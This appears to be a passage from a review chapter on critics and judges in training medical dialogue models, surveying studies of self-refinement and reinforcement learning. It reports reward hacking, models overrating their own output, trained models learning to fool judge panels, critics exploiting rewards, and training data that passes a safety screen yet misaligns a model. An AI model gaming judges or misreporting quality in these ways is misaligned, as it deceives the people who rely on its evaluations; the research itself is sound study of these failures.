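In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) started with 23 personal essays from college applications. One copy of a model edited each essay. Another copy, as critic and judge, gave advice and marks from 1 to 10 for grammar and punctuation, depth, detail, style and overall quality. The editor then rewrote the essay, and the cycle ran five times. The researchers also paid 23 people with a background in the humanities to mark the essays by the same rubric. Three people marked each version, and nobody saw two versions from the same run.

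With GPT-3.5 in both roles, the model and the people gave the original essays similar marks. The model's marks then rose well above the human ones and stayed there, while the human marks fell in the last round. Both sets of marks showed grammar and punctuation improving throughout, but for the other qualities the human marks showed no progress after the first revision, or a decline. GPT-4 also marked its essays too generously, though people thought its later versions were getting better.

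Pan and colleagues suspect that the scores are inflated because the editor and the judge share a blind spot. If both are built on a model whose standard for vivid writing is wrong, the editor will write to that standard and the judge will score the result highly. But one of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. When another copy of GPT-3.5 scored each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, its scores stayed close to the human ones. That copy had the same blind spots, so something in the shared conversation must have inflated the judge's scores.

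The researchers therefore varied how many earlier rounds the editor and the judge could see. The gap between model and human marks was clear when both saw one round, and larger when both saw three. When one saw a single round and the other saw three, the gap was no longer statistically significant. This is odd, because those pairs shared at least as much history as the pairs that saw one round each. With only 23 essays per condition, the test could have missed a moderate gap. The cause remains unclear, but a judge that hasn't taken part in the revisions is easy to set up and seems more reliable.

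### Bias towards the model's own writing

In *Pride and Prejudice*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024) measured how much models overrate their own work. With S and Q as before, they defined self-bias as the average of S(y) − Q(y) when a model scores its own output. They also measured whether the errors were skewed, since a few large overestimates can cancel many small underestimates in the average.

The researchers mainly tested translation into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. A translation lost one point for each minor error and five for each major error, down to a minimum of −25. To measure Q, they mostly compared translations automatically with a reference translation, but a graduate student also marked samples from Yoruba. By the student's marks, GPT-4 overrated its first translations by 8.1 points and its tenth revisions by 14.6. The gap rose from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini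 and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, close to the maximum of 25. The student found no measurable improvement in any of the three models' translations.

In one example, a scientist says that some mice used to be diabetic and no longer are. GPT-4 translated this to say that rats had developed diabetes. The table compares the results when GPT-4 found its own errors with those when a separate model, InstructScore, pointed them out.

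| Version | GPT-4's score, own feedback | Human score, own feedback | Human score, outside feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| First translation | −11 | −11 | −11 |
| First revision | −10 | −12 | −2 |
| Second revision | 0 | −11 | −1 |

Using its own feedback, GPT-4 changed "he added" to "he clarified" and then "he elaborated", but did not correct the statement that the rats had diabetes, and gave itself a perfect score. InstructScore, which could see the reference translation, told GPT-4 the location, type and severity of each error, but not how to correct it. Across GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini, this feedback improved the translations over five rounds and reduced the bias. The automatic quality measure used the same reference as InstructScore, which probably makes the result look somewhat better than it is.

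Some of the bias arises because models give higher scores to text in their own style. Xu and colleagues had another system translate 100 Yoruba sentences, then asked each model to paraphrase the translations without trying to improve them. GPT-4 and Gemini underrated the original translations and scored their paraphrases higher, even though quality had fallen. The revisions in the main experiment did become more fluent and easier to understand, so some of the improvement was real, but a fluent translation can still get the meaning wrong.

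Selection also inflates the scores. The loop kept a revision only if the model scored it higher than the previous version, and a revision can win because the judge made an error in its favour. Suppose the first draft and ten revisions are all equally good, and the judge's errors are independent and normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The highest score will then exceed the true quality by about 1.6σ on average, even though the judge is unbiased. Xu and colleagues saw something similar when they had a small Llama model choose the best of its own translations. The model's bias was 8.75 points with one candidate and 20.9 with 32. Selection can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4 overrated even its first translations, which had not been through selection.

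Newer models still favour their own work. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026) had eight recent models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, answer 620 questions from American doctors and rank all eight answers to each question. It compared the rank each model gave its own answer with the average rank the other seven gave it, so that real differences in quality would cancel out. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the others did, by 1.22 places on average. In 200 simulated consultations the advantage was smaller, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, and didn't clearly change with the length of the conversation.

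This preference matters most when a model rewrites someone else's text, as Gemini did with the real transcripts for the later AMIE. The rewritten version may score higher only because it sounds more like the judge.

### Correct answers changed to wrong ones

Asking a model to review its own answer can also make the answer worse, even when no score rewards the change. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to answer a question, review the answer and try again, with no new information. The table shows the percentage of correct answers before and after two rounds of review.

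| Model | School mathematics | Common-sense questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9 → 74.7 | 75.8 → 41.8 |
| GPT-4 | 95.5 → 89.0 | 82.0 → 80.0 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 91.5 → 90.0 | 84.0 → 83.0 |
| Llama 2 | 62.0 → 36.5 | 64.0 → 36.5 |

GPT-4-Turbo's losses of two or three questions out of 200 could be chance, but chance can't explain GPT-3.5's collapse on common-sense questions. Huang and colleagues explain that the wrong options in that test often look relevant, so asking the model to find problems with its answer pushes it towards another option.

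Earlier studies had reported gains on the same tests because they stopped the loop as soon as the answer was right. With this rule, GPT-3.5 rose from 75.8% to 89.7% on the common-sense questions. But the model could never change a correct answer to a wrong one, and on a multiple-choice test even random guesses would raise the score.

Poor first prompts, which Kamoi and colleagues also criticised, explain some other gains. Madaan and colleagues reported that Self-Refine raised success from 44% to 67% on a task where the model must write a text that uses all the words in a given list. When Huang and colleagues put the full requirement into the first prompt, the model succeeded 81.8% of the time without revision, and self-correction then lowered the figure to 75.1%.

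Later models are less fragile, but many still gain little. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 difficult problems from law, the humanities, mathematics and other fields. An answer passed only if it met every item on a checklist, which averaged about ten items. Over five turns of unaided revision, Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 29.5% to 31.3% and GPT-5 from 27.5% to 29.1%, while most of the weaker models stayed level or declined. Gemini could repair many of its faults once it was told what to look for. It reached 75.8% when the researchers showed it the complete checklist without saying which items it had missed.

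Models also find faults that aren't there. In *MatSciBench* (2025), a test of materials science, self-correction by five models worsened 342 answers and improved 233. In 69.6% of the cases where a correct answer became wrong, the cause was a criticism of something that had been right. The damage was greatest on easy questions, in line with Zhang's results on question answering. Results on medical questions are closer to neutral. *Can Large Language Models Self-Correct in Medical Question Answering?* (2026) reports that after reflecting on its answers, GPT-4o gained one percentage point on one set of exam questions and lost 0.8 and 1.8 points on two others.

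Some recent evidence is more positive. In *Refining Over Resampling*, later rounds of revision continued to fix answers while making few worse.

In a conversation, the stated source of a criticism can also influence a model. In *ROUNDS*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 1,035 medical cases over several turns and asked for a diagnosis. They then suggested a wrong diagnosis without adding new findings, attributing it either to experienced clinicians or to neighbours with no medical training. Final accuracy was between 4.6 and 38.2 percentage points lower when the suggestion was attributed to clinicians rather than neighbours. When they changed only the description of the source in a separate test of GPT-5-mini, a gap of about seven points remained.

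Patients can have a similar effect. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) examined patients who held on to their own beliefs about what was wrong, and found that most changes to the leading diagnosis came at the patient's first objection. A critic that writes like a senior doctor may be just as persuasive when it is wrong. Asking it to name the symptom or test result behind each suggestion would at least give the doctor model something to check.

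### Training on the judge's verdict

Training can make these errors permanent. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) had a small Qwen model answer school mathematics problems and judge its own answers without seeing the solutions. Zhou then trained the model to prefer answers it had accepted over answers it had rejected. After two rounds, the model accepted 94% of its answers, up from 72%, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%. When Zhou used the known solutions instead of the model's verdicts, the acceptance rate didn't inflate and accuracy rose slightly.

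Other models also accepted many of the same wrong answers. A larger Qwen judge accepted 77% of them after training, up from 57% before, and a Llama judge accepted 57%, up from 48%. Zhou also tried a panel of three judges from different companies that accepted an answer only if all three agreed. It still accepted 55% of the wrong answers in one run and 65% on average over three runs. Using the panel's verdict as the training reward made the problem worse, because the model learned to satisfy all three judges at once. It also became better at fooling a fourth judge that wasn't used in training.

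These figures are extreme partly because Zhou stopped the model from reasoning before it answered, which kept its accuracy low. The judge can overstate accuracy by at most the share of answers that are wrong, so a model that is right 90% of the time can't appear more than ten points better than it is. When Zhou allowed a similar model to reason, it was right 84% of the time before training, and the gap afterwards was only 8.6 points. In a repetition with a Google Gemma model, the failure occurred in only three of five training runs.

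The limit gives little reassurance about conversational AI. Nobody knows what share of a chatbot's replies are truly kind or ask the best question, so the amount of error the judge can make without exceeding the limit can't be calculated.

Judges also tend to reward length, although Zhou's accepted wrong answers got shorter. *MTalk-Bench* (2025), which tests multi-turn spoken conversation, found a length bias of 17.3% in model judges and 12.9% in people. Ansari and colleagues describe work by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues in which some judges gave long medical answers high scores even when the answers belonged to unrelated questions. It is usually easier for a critic to suggest an addition than a cut, so revision and judging can both favor longer answers.

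The evidence on warmth is less direct. Zhou notes earlier findings that judges favour agreeable answers, and that both people and models trained on human preferences sometimes choose a convincing answer over a correct one. In a medical dialogue, the doctor model can easily add a sentence of sympathy, but asking a better question requires some idea of what the patient might have. If both raise the score equally, training will probably produce more sympathy. Sympathy may still help patients, but a judge should score it separately from the quality of the questions.

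Correcting scores for length has drawbacks. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) lowers the scores of answers longer than a typical response and raises those of shorter ones. If a critic rightly asked AMIE to warn about taking ibuprofen with lisinopril, the extra sentence would slightly lower the answer's score under this rule. Shorter answers don't prove that quality has improved, either. In *Health-SCORE* (2026), training against written criteria for health conversations cut the average answer from 683 to 364 tokens, but according to the paper, the model could still be using other shortcuts.

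### Why a critic makes a weak filter

Filtering out bad dialogues with a critic or judge before training works less well if the writer can keep trying until something passes. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a stress test at Anthropic, which found that training data written through repeated attempts to pass a safety screen can pass it and still misalign a model.

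Unlike that writer, the doctor model in a critic loop is not trying to beat the screen, but repeated attempts weaken a filter even without that intention. Suppose 20 of 100 dialogues contain a serious fault, and a filter passes all the good ones and 5% of the bad ones. It keeps 81 dialogues, of which one is bad. Now suppose the model gets up to 20 attempts at each dialogue but never fixes the fault, and each attempt at a bad dialogue has an independent 5% chance of passing. About 13 of the 20 bad dialogues will pass, and the training data will be 14% bad instead of 1%.

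A critic loop may do worse than this calculation predicts, because the writer receives the critic's objections after each attempt. Passing on the fourth revision is therefore weaker evidence of a dialogue's quality than passing immediately. Developers need to make the final selection using a check that had no part in the revisions. They should also test the trained model's behaviour, since a fault may not be visible in any single dialogue.

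Better screening of the data may help, but probably not enough. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) describes an automated auditor that estimates how strongly and how broadly a dataset pushes a model towards bad behaviour. A language model given these estimates removed problematic examples more accurately. Editing real training data this way often improved the trained model's answers to multiple-choice questions about its conduct, but did not clearly improve its actual behaviour.

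### Remedies and their limits

The easiest remedy is a separate judge. Pan and colleagues' results support using at least a fresh copy of the model that is given only the finished text, and Ansari and colleagues recommend panels of judges from different model families. A mixed panel should dilute each model's preference for its own style, but Zhou's results show that it offers much less protection against errors that all the judges find plausible.

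Zhou had more success changing the order of the judge's work. When told to recompute the solution before deciding, the judge still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. That fell to 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing it with the proposed one. The judge could see the proposed answer in both cases, so that answer had apparently been influencing its calculation.

Having the judge write its own answer before it reads the response requires a judge that can solve the problem. Zhou's judge could solve 93% of the problems it was given. A weaker judge did slightly worse on programming problems when it had to answer first. The method also requires a final answer that can be compared with the judge's. A medical judge could write its own differential diagnosis from the patient's statements before reading the doctor's, but a judge deciding whether a reply was kind has no equivalent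 answer to write first.

The evidence is strongest for outside facts, but they help only with what they cover. When Lee and colleagues told models which checklist items they had missed, Claude Opus 4.1's pass rate rose from 18.7% to 98.4% in five turns. The final grade used the same checklist, so this measures how well the model follows accurate instructions more than how well it writes. When told about only half of the items, models fixed those and still struggled with the rest. Similarly, a critic that knows a patient's diagnosis but has no information about drug interactions can help mainly with the diagnosis.

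A small human spot check can reveal which way a judge errs. In *ROUNDS*, Fang and colleagues used a model to decide whether free-text diagnoses matched the correct ones when simpler scoring couldn't settle it. Two resident physicians reviewed 70 of its decisions, which probably took them a few hours. They found that it rarely rejected a valid match, but they confirmed only 68.7% of the matches it had accepted, so its errors mostly inflated the tested models' scores.

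*Pairing Expert Critique with LLM-Driven Refinement* (2026) compared original answers with revisions based on human experts' written comments and revisions based only on their votes. The median rating rose from 7 to 8 with either method, and the two methods did not differ significantly. The original answer still had the highest average rating on 18 of the 50 questions, so even expert feedback does not justify replacing every original answer.

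Stopping early limits the damage from further rounds. *PAIR-SAFE* (2026) revises a chatbot's replies in mental health conversations when a judge rates them inadequate. Most of the improvement came from the first revision, and additional rounds brought no significant gain. The system's own judge scored the replies, so the true benefit may have ended even sooner.

Models are poor at deciding when to stop revising. In *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026), GPT-4o repeatedly rewrote its own instructions without evidence that they were failing. Around 30% of the distinct words in each version were new. By the fiftieth version, it described a "remarkable evolution", although it had kept the same eight sections and changed labels such as "Enhanced" to "Unbounded". Lee and colleagues found the opposite problem. Their models typically stopped revising after three or four turns, when most of their answers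 still failed the checklist. A developer would do better to set the number of rounds in advance, using human ratings from a sample of conversations to find where the improvement ends.

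## Training a critic to give advice the model can use

AMIE's critic used the same four criteria throughout, and its training never rewarded it for helpful advice. Two newer methods train the critic itself, rewarding it for comments that lead the generator to a better revision, because a comment can be correct without improving the reply.

### How a correct critique can fail

The generator may not use a critic's advice. In Jiang and colleagues' experiment, models told that their multiple-choice answer was wrong often kept returning to one or two options they had already tried. Neither the models' confidence nor their familiarity with the subject explained their resistance to feedback, and different models got stuck on different questions. A critic may therefore need to be tailored to the model it advises.

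The generator may also be unable to follow the critic's advice. *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a user asks what material goes into a steel rocking chair, and the generator replies only that steel is a structural element in chairs. The critic's suggestions include citing academic studies. The generator cannot look any up, so it attributes a remark about rocking chairs to an apparently invented study in the *Journal of Materials Science*.

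A model can follow a better critic's advice less closely. Kim and colleagues had an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model revise 1,000 pieces of writing, first with comments from a critic of the same size and then with comments from one four times larger. A judge rated the larger critic's comments 0.13 points higher on a ten-point scale, but the writer's adherence to them was 0.22 points lower, and the revised texts were only 0.09 points better. Giving the same comments to a larger writer had much more effect, raising adherence by 1.00 and the improvement in the text by 0.31.

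One example, chosen to illustrate the problem, is a martial-arts story about calligraphy. The small critic suggested adding a rival and giving the mentor a bigger role, and the writer did both. The large critic suggested redesigning the symbolism, the characters' motives, the climax, the ending and the dialogue to fit together. The writer took a few symbols from this advice and made none of the other changes. The large critic's comments scored 9.00 for quality and 3.50 for adherence, while the small critic's scored 8.33 and 8.75.

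Even when a reply improves after a critique, the critique may not be the cause. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in good answers and asked models to improve them. Gemini 3 Flash repaired 86.3% of the errors without feedback and 95.6% with it. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, repaired 42.7% without feedback and 77.9% with it. If a critic had given Gemini that feedback, it would have been responsible for only about one in ten of the repairs.

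### Scoring a critique by the revisions it leads to

Yu and colleagues have the critic write four critiques of the same first reply, y₀. For each critique c, the generator writes five revisions, and a judge compares each revision with y₀ twice, in opposite orders. The critique's utility is the revisions' average score over the ten verdicts:

U(c) = (wins + ½ × ties) / 10.

Training makes critiques with high utility more likely. If p(c) is the probability that the original critic writes c, the target probability is

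p*(c) = p(c) × exp(U(c)/β) / Z.

Z is approximately the average of exp(U/β) over the four critiques, and β controls how far the critic may depart from its original habits. The researchers set β to 0.1, so each extra 0.1 of utility multiplies a critique's target probability by about 2.7 relative to the others. The new critic, p_θ, learns by minimising the squared gap between its actual change and the target change:

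loss = ½ × [log(p_θ(c)/p(c)) − U(c)/β + log Z]².

The generator's weights don't change. The researchers applied this method to 8,000 first replies from four Llama models, which gave 320,000 verdicts for each critic. A fifth of the replies were in dialogue, and the rest were in summarisation, question answering, mathematics and programming.

For comparison, other critics were trained in a simpler way. A judge picked the better of two critiques without seeing any revision, and the critic learned to write critiques more like the chosen one. The table shows the dialogue results for two of the five critics, as judged by GPT-4. The first replies averaged 6.23 for quality.

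| Source of the critique | Preference for the revision, % (ties count half) | Quality of the revision, 1–10 |
|---|---|---|
| No critique, the model simply rewrites | 75.2 | 6.96 |
| Llama 3 70B, untrained as a critic | 82.6 | 7.08 |
| Llama 3 8B, untrained as a critic | 75.8 | 7.02 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on preferred critiques | 68.7 | 6.71 |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on utility | 87.0 | 7.17 |
| Llama 2 7B, untrained as a critic | 83.5 | 7.16 |
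| Llama 2 7B, trained on preferred critiques | 79.2 | 7.13 |
| Llama 2 7B, trained on utility | 90.4 | 7.28 |

In dialogue, training on utility improved all five critics by 7 to 21 points of preference, while training on preferred critiques made three of them worse. Aligner, a separate model that rewrites replies directly, scored 47.3%, slightly worse than leaving the replies unchanged.

Rewriting without a critique raised quality by 0.73 points, and the best trained critic added another 0.32, so about 70% of the total improvement needed no critic. The untrained Llama 3 8B critic added almost nothing. Weak advice can also lower a strong generator's score. When Llama 3 70B revised its own replies across all five tasks, it scored 87.5% without a critique, 79.4% with the untrained 8B critic and 89.1% with the trained one.

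Three doctoral students also compared the Llama 3 8B critics on 200 cases, 40 of them dialogue. In dialogue, they preferred revisions from the utility-trained critic to those from the untrained one by 22 to 9, with the rest tied. But they preferred revisions from the critic trained on preferred critiques to those from the utility-trained critic by 17 to 14. Forty cases are too few to show which of these two is better, but the students' votes don't reflect the 18-point gap GPT-4 found between them. Across all five tasks, the students favored the utility-trained critic over the one trained on preferred critiques by 95 to 54.

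The students' votes also show that a critique's appeal is a poor guide to its effect. In dialogue, the students preferred the utility-trained critic's comments to the untrained 70B model's by 32 to 3, but they preferred the resulting revisions by only 16 to 11. Pairs of students agreed on 74 to 80% of the revisions but only 59 to 63% of the critiques, which is a good reason to score the revisions.

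A critique can be easy to follow but wrong. One user asked for a recipe for koldskål, a sweet Danish buttermilk dessert, and the chatbot listed chopped vegetables. The critic trained on preferred critiques responded that koldskål is a soup with pickled vegetables, and the chatbot then wrote a recipe with pickled cabbage. The utility-trained critic correctly called it a dessert.

### Checking whether the model followed the advice

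Because a better revision doesn't prove that the critique helped, Kim and colleagues have their judge read the whole chain of x, y₀, c and y₁. It rates four things from 1 to 10:

- whether the critique identifies a real and important weakness that the writer can fix,
- whether the revision follows the critique,
- whether the revision improves the aspect that the critique was about,
- whether both the critique and the revision stay faithful to the request.

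The judge then gives a separate final score, T(x, y₀, c, y₁), also from 1 to 10, which is not an average of the four ratings. The judge is instructed to give a low score if the text improved for reasons unrelated to the critique.

The draft that recommended water and a painkiller for morning headaches shows how this differs from utility. Suppose one critique says, "Take a complete history and rule out the dangerous causes before giving advice." That is accurate, but no model can take a complete history in one reply. Revisions based on it add sympathy and a paragraph on common causes of headaches, but contain no questions. Another critique says, "Ask whether anyone else at home has headaches." This is a smaller request and doesn't address the painkiller advice, but the revisions include the question. The scores in this table are invented.

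| Method | "Take a complete history" | "Ask whether anyone else has headaches" |
|---|---|---|
| Rating the critique alone, 1–10 | 9 | 6 |
| Utility (Yu and colleagues) | 7 wins, 2 ties, 1 loss: U = 0.8 | 8 wins, 2 losses: U = 0.8 |
| Four ratings (Kim and colleagues): weakness, followed, targeted gain, faithful | 9, 2, 2, 8 | 7, 9, 8, 9 |
| Final score T | 3 | 8 |

Rating the critiques alone would train the critic to demand complete histories. Utility gives both critiques the same score because the judge rated the longer reply highly. If the judge had identified the extra paragraph as padding, the utility of demanding a history would have fallen to about 0.5, and both methods would have scored the question higher. The methods differ only when a reply improves, or seems to improve, for a reason other than the critique.

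### Training the critic and the writer in turn

Kim and colleagues alternate between two updates. In the critic's update, the writer stays fixed. The critic writes four critiques of the same text, the writer revises the text once for each, and the judge gives each chain a score Tᵢ. The critic then learns from how each score compares with the rest of its group:

Aᵢ = (Tᵢ − mean of the four scores) / standard deviation of the four scores.

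A positive A makes the critique more likely, and a negative A makes it less likely. If the group contained only the two headache critiques, the mean would be 5.5 and the standard deviation 2.5, so A would be −1 for the critique about the complete history and +1 for the one about the question.

In the writer's update, the new critic stays fixed and comments on fresh texts. A judge that can't see the critiques compares each revision with its original, and the researchers keep 2,000 pairs in which the revision won. The writer then learns to prefer y₁ to y₀ when it sees only the request, by minimising

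−log σ(β × [log(π(y₁|x)/π_old(y₁|x)) − log(π(y₀|x)/π_old(y₀|x))]).

Here π is the writer in training, π_old is a frozen copy from before the update, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Unlike AMIE's critic, this one isn't given a hidden answer, so it can't leak one into the training data. The cycle runs three times, on the theory that each round may make some earlier advice redundant and let the writer use advice that was previously too difficult.

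Qwen3-8B was both the writer and the critic, and gpt-oss-120B, a larger OpenAI model, was the judge. Before training, the writer scored 72.33 out of 100 on a writing test. The table shows how much its score rose from revising its texts once and how much from training on revisions.

| Source of the critique | Gain from one revision | Gain after training the writer |
|---|---|---|
| No critique | 0.97 | – |
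| The same general advice for every text | 1.01 | – |
| Trained critic's comments on a different text | 0.55 | – |
| gpt-oss-120B, untrained as a critic | 1.49 | 3.08 |
| Critic rewarded for the critique alone | 1.90 | 2.85 |
| Critic rewarded for a better revision | 2.11 | 3.30 |
| Critic rewarded for the whole chain | 2.78 | 3.63 |
| Whole chain, with alternating updates | – | 4.39 |

The first three rows are the controls that the AMIE and Self-Refine dialogue experiments lacked. About a third of the best critic's gain from one revision came from revising at all, and the rest depended on comments about the right text. In the balloon game, random tips worked as well as the critic's, but here comments about the wrong text did worse than no comments, presumably because a story gives the critic more to diagnose. A second revision without comments may also return to the same problems as the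 first. Lee and colleagues observed that reasoning models repeatedly fixed only the aspects they had addressed at first.

The critic rewarded for a better revision resembles Yu and colleagues' method, but uses one revision per critique instead of five. Checking the whole chain beat this critic by 0.67 points on a single revision, but by only 0.33 after the writer's training. The gap probably shrank partly because the researchers discarded failed revisions before training the writer, which hides some of a poor critic's mistakes.

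We can also expect a modest difference because both methods compare critiques of the same text, so any improvement that every revision would have made anyway cancels out. In Yu and colleagues' formula, such an improvement raises U and log Z together. The problem remains when some critiques prompt more padding than others, or when rewriting alone beats y₀ so reliably that every critique scores close to 1.

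Alternating the updates added another 0.76 points, but the critic's adaptation may not have caused the gain. The comparison version trained the critic once and the writer once, on the same total amount of data. In the alternating version, the writer also learned from its own newer texts in the second and third rounds. Three rounds of writer training with a frozen critic would have separated the two effects.

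The evidence for fitting the critic to the writer is more direct. Kim and colleagues trained three copies of the same critic, each for a different writer, and then used each one to train Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B produced a gain of 3.63 points. The critics trained for a smaller Qwen model and a smaller Llama model produced gains of 2.75 and 2.29 points, both smaller than the gain from the untrained 120B critic.

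Three university students compared texts for 50 of the writing prompts without knowing which system had produced them. By majority vote, they preferred the writer trained with the whole-chain critic to the original writer by 42 to 3, and to the one trained with the 120B critic by 35 to 7. They preferred the alternating version to the single-stage one by 36 to 5. The students did not compare the whole-chain reward with the simpler reward for a better revision, so only automatic scores support checking each link.

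### How the judge's errors reach the critic

In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to maximise how often a fixed model corrects code successfully, which a developer can check by running the code. Yu and colleagues and Kim and colleagues work on dialogue and creative writing, where they can measure success only by a judge's opinion, so the critic learns whatever the judge rewards.

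Don-Yehiya and colleagues found a worrying error of this kind. They selected the cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the planted fault, so a good judge should have preferred it. Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in 80.9% of cases when Qwen3-8B had written the revisions, but in only 54.6% when the stronger Gemini 3 Flash had. With feedback from real users, the figures were 54% and 34%. These figures are less certain, because the automatic check for whether a revision had fixed the fault agreed poorly with human readers in those cases. But if the pattern holds, a reward based on comparing replies would often give a critic no credit for finding faults that a strong generator can't find alone.

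Showing the judge the critique helps it check for the suggested change, but a bad critique can also mislead it. If Kim and colleagues' judge didn't recognize that pickled vegetables don't belong in koldskål, it could give the comment about them high marks at every step, because the comment names a weakness, the chatbot follows it, and the revised recipe includes the pickles. Yu and colleagues' judge never sees the critique, so it can't be misled in this way.

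Neither method seems to need an especially accurate judge, though the evidence is partly circular. Yu and colleagues retrained their Llama 3 8B critic with five other judges. Even the weakest, which was right only 54% of the time on a standard test of judges, raised the dialogue score from 75.8% to 79.9%. When the critic served as its own judge, the score reached 85.3%, despite models' known bias towards their own writing. But GPT-4 did the final scoring, and it may share some of the judges' preferences. Kim and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 of their chains, and it ranked pairs of critiques in the same order as the original judge 78% of the time, excluding ties, though Zhou's panels showed that models can agree on a mistake.

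Critics can also learn to exploit their reward. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes models that were rewarded for matching human critiques. When the reward counted how many of the human points a model covered, the model listed far too many criticisms. Under a stricter measure, it eventually began repeating the same criticism. Scoring the revision removes the incentive to list too many criticisms, but the critic still has an incentive to please the judge.

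This is more dangerous when the generator obeys every comment. *ReCrit* (2026) instead trains the answering model, using science questions and feedback that randomly opposes its answer, supports it or stays neutral. It rewards the model for correcting a mistake and penalizes it for abandoning a correct answer. A similar reward for conversation would again need a judge to determine which replies were right.

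Both critic-training studies worked with single pieces of text. In Yu and colleagues' dialogue task, the critic sees a conversation, but only the chatbot's latest reply is revised. Kim and colleagues list dialogue among the areas they have yet to test. Scoring critiques of whole consultations would take far more computation. Testing four critiques with five replays each, at AMIE's average of 21 turns per consultation, would require 420 turns of simulated conversation per patient. Five replays might also be too few to average out chance differences in how easy the simulated patient is.

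## ResidencyRL: turning the critic's verdict into a training reward

AMIE learned by imitating the doctor's turns in consultations that a critic had helped to improve. In ResidencyRL (August 2026), Liévin and colleagues at Google dropped both the critique and the revision. Instead, they trained Gemini 3.5 Flash using a judge's scores of its complete consultations, including the diagnosis and treatment plan it filed at the end of each one.

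### Several attempts at the same patient

A single score is a poor measure of how well the model did, because some patients are harder than others. ResidencyRL therefore uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares several attempts at the same case, much as Kim and colleagues compared four critiques of one text. Training then raises the probability of everything the model wrote in consultations that scored above the group's average and lowers it for consultations that scored below.

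Older methods use a second network to predict how well a conversation will go. Researchers call that network a critic too, although it writes no comments. *DOCTOR-R1* (Lai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that such predictions are unreliable for long medical conversations and that the group average is a more stable basis for comparison.

Here are four hypothetical attempts at the case of the woman whose blood pressure pill, lisinopril, made her lips swell. The scores are invented.

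| What the model did | Score | Difference from the average |
|---|---|---|
| Asked the pill's name and made the right diagnosis | 2.6 | +0.9 |
| Did the same, with a weaker follow-up plan | 2.4 | +0.7 |
| Never asked the name and diagnosed a food allergy | 1.3 | −0.4 |
| Asked the name and made the right diagnosis, but invented a family history in its notes | 0.5 | −1.2 |

The last attempt contains the crucial question, and training on it makes both that question and the invention slightly less likely. The method can't identify which sentence raised or lowered the score. It relies on the expectation that, over thousands of groups, the crucial question should appear more often in winning attempts than in losing ones.

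This design avoids the hindsight problem in AMIE's replays. Each attempt starts without the diagnosis or any memory of the other attempts, so the model can't use the answer to choose its questions. The hidden facts affect only the score. In the earlier example of 100 patients with morning headaches, imitation could teach a model to ask about other people in the house only 5% of the time. With GRPO, attempts that ask would score much higher in the five cases of carbon monoxide poisoning and at most slightly lower in the other 95, so the model should learn to ask every patient. This prediction follows from the design, but nobody has tested it. The effect would be weaker if the program divided each difference by the spread of scores in its group, as Kim and colleagues did, because a trivial difference between attempts at an ordinary patient could then count as much as a missed poisoning.

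ResidencyRL gives up the critic's advice. AMIE's critic could suggest a question that the doctor model would never have asked by itself, whereas GRPO can only strengthen behavior the model already shows occasionally. *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents* (Murphy and Saenz, 2026) shows where this becomes a problem. A small model fine-tuned on example cases that included no high-risk patients never chose emergency treatment, so reinforcement learning would have had no instances of that choice to reward.

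### Patients who hold things back

The training set has 57,453 cases, each built around one of 81 reasons for seeing care. Some reasons are symptoms, such as shortness of breath or abdominal pain. Others, such as travel advice or prescription refills, can involve no new illness, and AMIE's training included few such visits. Every case still has a diagnosis. A program draws the patient's age, ethnicity and home city from American statistics and adds a personality, a level of health literacy and a willingness to talk. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a larger Google model, writes the case using a public dataset that links symptoms to diseases. It also checks the cases and rejects or repairs those that make no medical sense.

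Most of the cases (49,870) are ordinary consultations. In each of another 5,000, the diagnosis depends on one hidden fact. The case file records the fact, the question that brings it out, and the likely diagnoses with and without it. For example, if a severe headache came on suddenly, that suggests bleeding around the brain instead of migraine. Carbon monoxide at home would also fit, since environmental exposures are one of the four kinds of hidden fact.

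The remaining 2,583 cases are adversarial. For example, a patient having a heart attack may play down the symptoms, blame something harmless and resist going to hospital. The patient gives in after one direct question at the mildest of three levels, but at the hardest keeps up the deception for several turns and deflects even direct questions. Other adversarial patients conceal abuse, lie about their age or push for drugs they shouldn't have. Adversarial cases make up 2% of the training mix, compared with 15% for the hidden-fact cases.

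In ResidencyRL, Gemini 3.5 Flash plays every patient. Its rules are stricter than AMIE's, which let a carpal tunnel patient reveal nearly all her symptoms at once. The patient volunteers its main complaint and worries, but reveals medication and medical history only when asked directly. If the doctor asks several questions at once, the patient answers only the first. Replies stay under about 50 words, and the simulator checks each one for eleven known faults, such as excessive cooperation, before sending it. The simulator can't see the doctor's reasoning or notes, so it can't accidentally confirm a suspicion.

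Liévin and colleagues print a training conversation with the lisinopril patient, Wendi, who is 33, polite and terse. The model first checks that her breathing is normal and her tongue isn't swollen, then asks about medication, particularly blood pressure drugs. She says she takes a blood pressure pill. When the model asks for its exact name and how long she has been taking it, she says it is lisinopril, which she started about two weeks ago. The model submits the correct diagnosis, rates the case as an emergency and recommends stopping the drug at once and monitoring her airway in hospital.

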